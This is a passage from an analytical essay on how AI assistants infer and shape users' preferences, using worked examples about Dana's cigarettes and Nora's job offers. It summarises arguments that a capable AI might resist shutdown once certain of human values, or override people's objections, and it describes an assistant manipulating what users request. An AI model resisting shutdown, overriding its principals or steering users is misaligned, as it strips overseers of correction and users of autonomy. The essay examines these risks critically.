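For Dana, acting now is worth 1.6, because refusing is the better of the two actions. Suppose a question costs her 1 in annoyance and her answer reveals what she wants. The assistant then does the right thing in either case, and asking is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 9

so it should ask.

The method was tested on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when given more time to think, even where questions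 would have helped.

In both studies, the machine always had a correct answer to find. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each player a house to build, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users whose intentions they had fixed in advance. The results are good evidence that a machine can efficiently discover what someone wants, but only when that person wants something definite.

### What the numbers measure

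Dana's answer may depend on how the assistant asks. "Do you still want to quit?" could lead her to cancel the order, and "Shall I send your usual brand?" could lead her to confirm it. Suppose the wording alone decides, and produces each answer half the time. An assistant that follows her answer will order half the time and refuse half the time, so asking is worth

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1.6 − 1 = −1.2

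This is worse than refusing without asking. Suppose instead that her answer matches what she wants with probability r, whichever request she wants. Asking is then worth 20.4r − 11.4, which is better than refusing when r is above about 0.64, so asking can be worthwhile even if her answer is fairly unreliable.

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what Dana wants. Ordering gains her 10 points if the pack is what she wants, and 0.6 is the probability that it is. If Schelling was right that nothing in her determines whether she wants it, there is no fact for that probability to describe.

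A developer could keep the numbers but treat them as weights, so that Dana's evening side counts for 0.6 and her morning side for 0.4. The averages would stay the same, and the assistant would still refuse. But asking could no longer be worth 9, because no answer could show which side was right. Asking would annoy Dana, and unless it led her to form a new want, the assistant would still do best to refuse afterward.

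The payoffs also put both sides of Dana on one scale. If the penalty for ordering against the morning request were 10 instead of 20, ordering would be worth 2 on average, slightly better than refusing. The developer can be right or wrong about that penalty if the payoffs describe one definite want, but if they describe two sides with no common scale, the developer has to choose it, and the choice decides whether Dana gets the pack.

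### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a different objection to assistance games, which applies even if people have definite wants. Once Nora's assistant is certain that the kettle is worth 6 to her, it gains nothing more from her veto. A very capable AI might reason in the same way about its off switch. While it is uncertain, an attempt to shut it down is evidence that it is pursuing the wrong goal. But it could do better by its own standards if it avoided the shutdown, studied people until it had learned all it could, and then acted on what it had learned. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

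Defenders reply that an AI that had really learned what people want would be right to act on it even if they objected, just as a good parent doesn't obey everything a furious toddler says. This is fair if the AI's learning leads to the right answer, and Arbital accepts that such an AI would largely solve the alignment problem. But the AI learns by applying assumptions about how behaviour relates to wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot correct those assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI, supposedly built to satisfy human preferences, that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It would ask people about the colour, which it is uncertain about, but not about the paperclips, which it has no doubt about.

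The danger is much smaller for a shopping assistant that its developer can switch off. But according to Arbital's article, if no possible evidence could settle which utility function is correct, the AI averages over the candidates and behaves as if it had a single fixed one. Dana's assistant would then apply the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 every night, and its uncertainty would give it no reason to listen to her.

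### Acting where the readings agree

Arbital's argument does not apply when one outcome is nearly the best under every candidate utility function, since the AI can choose that outcome. A cautious designer could build on this by having the assistant list the plausible readings of a request and do only what is acceptable under all of them. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar rule to the wishes of humanity.

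Under this rule, an assistant has reason to look for further options. Suppose it could send Dana nicotine gum tonight, which would be worth 3 if she wants the cigarettes and 4 if she wants to stick to her plan. The gum isn't the best choice on either reading, but it does no harm on either, and its average of 3.4 is higher than the average for ordering the cigarettes or refusing. The assistant can recommend it even if there is no fact about which reading is correct.

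*CLAIM* (2026) describes a practical way to measure agreement. Several different language models answer the same query, and a program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten models all say that Nora wants tea, H is 0. If six would order Dana's pack and four would refuse, H is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. A high value is a signal to ask a question. But models that learned from similar text may share a mistake, and they may disagree because they lack a fact about Dana that she could easily supply.

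A harder problem is deciding which readings count. If the list includes the theory that Nora hates tea and makes it by accident, the assistant can never bring her any. If it includes only readings that most people find natural, the designer has already made the normative assumptions that the rule was supposed to avoid. Defenders can answer that people agree more easily on which readings are absurd than on which one is right. This seems true of everyday requests, and it lets an assistant do a great deal without a theory of wanting, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the shop has run out of gum.

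### Recognising that there is no answer

For cases where the readings disagree, the blogger Dynomight proposes that an AI can hold back if people's values don't settle the question. It doesn't need to extend human values to every strange situation, as long as it aims to do what people want and can recognise such cases. One example is whether people prefer an Earth with 100 billion moderately happy inhabitants or one with 30 billion very happy ones, to which Dynomight thinks the correct answer is "No". Some questions would baffle a person, and an AI can learn to predict which ones.

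Dynomight argues that the hard part of AI safety is making an AI care about what we want, and gives the whole argument about a 35 per cent chance of being correct. Dynomight considers the weakest step to be the claim that drawing the boundary isn't hard.

Predicting whether people would be baffled would probably identify the question about populations, but it would miss Dana's case. She is confident both at breakfast and at 11 pm, and her friends have firm opinions on both sides. The wine buyers whose offers depended on arbitrary digits weren't baffled either.

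Existing detectors mostly look for preferences that a user has but hasn't stated. In one of the prompts in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a model rates from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open and must ask for clarification above a set threshold. The model must consider whether the user would be satisfied with any valid option or has a specific preference that they failed to state. This distinction is useful for a coffee order, but Nora's choice between teaching and translating fits neither description, because she cares a great deal which job she gets and has no hidden preference to state. The model might well give her request a high score, but it would then ask her for an answer she doesn't have.

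Models' doubts are also an unreliable guide to whether they have understood a person. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models that followed a partner's instructions to place pieces. When given images, all three models questioned the partner more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but the signal was too weak to separate wrong placements from right ones. That task always had a correct piece, and detecting that a person has no definite want should be harder than detecting a misunderstood instruction.

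A better test would repeat the question at different times and in different words, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for annotators. But asking the question can change the preference being measured. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment*, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If Nora says "teaching" on Monday only because she has to give an answer, having said it may lead her to repeat it on Friday. The assistant would then record a stable preference that its own question had helped to create.

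Even a good detector of unsettled wants would raise many false alarms if such wants are uncommon. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 have no settled answer, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. The assistant will hold back on 67 requests, 49 of which it should have carried out. It will also act on two requests where it should have held back.

Doing nothing is also a choice, and it doesn't always favour what Dana wants in the morning. Suppose she has a standing weekly delivery of cigarettes, and in the morning she asks the assistant to cancel it before midnight. At 11 pm she tells it to leave the delivery alone. Her wants are the same as before, but now the cigarettes will arrive if the assistant does nothing. The outcome depends on how the shop takes orders, and a cigarette seller could set up its ordering so that a cautious assistant would let the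 sale go through.

The rule works better for rare and drastic actions. One of Dynomight's examples is an AI that plans to release a virus carrying an anti-cancer gene. Waiting would mean more deaths if the gene works, but it would give people time to check for a disastrous side effect before a release that nobody could undo. Here Dynomight worries more about predicting effects than about understanding values. An AI that takes 100 actions a day, each 99.999 per cent safe, would cause a calamity about every 1,000 days on average, so it would have to judge the safety of its actions as a group.

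Competition could also weaken the boundary. If one country's AI attacks another's computer systems, and giving that AI more freedom makes it more effective, the defenders will be under pressure to loosen their own AI's limits. Dynomight presents this as a serious problem and offers no solution. It is a reason to doubt that developers would keep to the boundary, even if they could draw it easily.

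### Keeping to the task

Another approach is for the system to do what the person meant by an instruction and nothing more. If Nora asks for the price of a kettle, the assistant reports the price and stops. It doesn't need to predict whether she would be happier with fewer appliances. Many ordinary tools work this way, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers might build even very powerful systems by combining tools of limited scope.

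Companies also want general assistants that stay with a person from one task to the next, and these are harder to limit. Suppose an assistant gets 5 points for each day of successful shopping and 2 for each day of helping Dana with a plan to quit. If it tries to maximise its total, it gains by steering her towards shopping, since ten days of shopping earn 50 points and ten days of helping her quit earn 20. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive, and it arises even if the assistant carries out every request perfectly.

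They suggest giving the assistant a ranking that is complete within a schedule of tasks but has gaps between schedules. It would prefer a good shopping trip to a bad one, and good advice about quitting to bad advice, but it would have no preference between ten days of shopping trips and ten days of giving advice. Nora's inability to rank her two job offers is the same kind of gap. The assistant would then have no reason to influence what Dana asks for. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on AIs that don't resist shutdown, and say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

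The remedy addresses manipulation, but Dana's conflict arises within a single task. Both her instructions are narrow and clear, and nothing in the task determines whether the later one replaces the earlier. Keeping an AI system to its task also requires reliable control, which OpenAI lacked with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base the rule on the assistant's role. People expect a nurse, a lawyer or a shop assistant to behave in certain ways, and those expectations don't depend on a complete account of what each patient or customer wants. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this. When annotators judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, they apply a standard for assistants, regardless of what they would privately like to read.

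They suggest that a good assistant admits what it doesn't know about a person. When her options seem incomparable, it helps her choose without pretending one is better. It also gives her values some priority over her immediate requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. This is sensible advice for Nora's job offers, even if there is no fact about which job she prefers.

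In Dana's case, the norms conflict. If quitting is one of her values, respect for her values favours refusing the order, while respect for her autonomy favours carrying it out. A critic can fairly object that this only moves the problem from her wants to the norms, and that somebody still has to decide which norm takes priority.

One advantage of the move is that people can settle a norm in advance and in public. Suppose the assistant's developer adopts the rule that a restriction users place on themselves takes 24 hours to lift. Dana can read the rule before she makes her morning request, and anyone can check whether the assistant obeyed it. The rule doesn't depend on what she wants deep down. It will sometimes serve her badly, because she must wait a day even if she has truly changed her mind. Under American law, the opposite rule applied to clients of a weight-loss farm, and it didn't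 depend on what each client really wanted either.

People will disagree about the norms as well, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. Li describes some difficulties with this. Nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient and doctors accurate diagnosis, so an average of their judgements could suit neither. Public consultation also leaves affected groups with the work of explaining what they need, and those with fewer meetings, organisations and free evenings may have less influence. These difficulties are a serious objection to any claim that negotiated norms are automatically fair, but they apply at least as strongly when a company writes the rules alone.

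Li also discusses a 2025 proposal by Joe Edelman and colleagues to record values along with the reasons that justify them. A preference for cigarettes at 11 pm could be a product of addiction, and the preference alone would not show this. Recording a value with its justification lets people examine that justification before they turn the value into a norm.

### Helping people make up their minds

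The remaining approach accepts that people often form their preferences as they go. *Constructive Alignment* treats a person's preferences as layers that influence one another, from passing urges, through practical goals and commitments, to broad values. An AI's actions change the world and these layers. The aim is to keep changes to the layers coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection, and to leave her more able to decide for herself.

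Nora has no preference yet between her job offers, but an assistant could arrange a day in a classroom and a day at a translation agency, which may help her form one. It could ask Dana on a calm afternoon how she would like it to handle late orders, and go through a few past evenings with her. Asking a question may help a person form a want even when it cannot reveal one, and the earlier calculation left out this effect.

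Critics can object that this permits a machine to shape people. The influence is also likely to be greatest where it is hardest to judge, because people with weak preferences are the easiest to sway and have the least basis for saying afterwards that the resulting preferences aren't their own. Carroll and colleagues found with Bob's feed that the same numbers can fit both a welcome change and an unwelcome one.

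*Constructive Alignment* supplies much of the reply. An assistant already influences what people want when it asks a question, ranks options or displays information. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two contain the same information, and the assistant has to present the figures somehow. Schools, public health campaigns and the rules of informed consent all shape preferences or limit how others may shape them. Since developers can't avoid influencing preferences, they do better to limit that influence openly.

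This is a persuasive argument against pretending to be neutral, but it doesn't establish where the limits should be. The assistant could take some precautions without much theory, such as describing each option in more than one way, telling Nora why it is suggesting something, favouring steps she can reverse, and taking no commission from either employer. She could also agree to the process before it begins and review it afterwards. But her later approval is weak evidence, because the process may have produced it. If the class behaves well on her trial day and the agency's computers break down, she may take the teaching job partly because of the dates the assistant chose, and still be glad of it for years.
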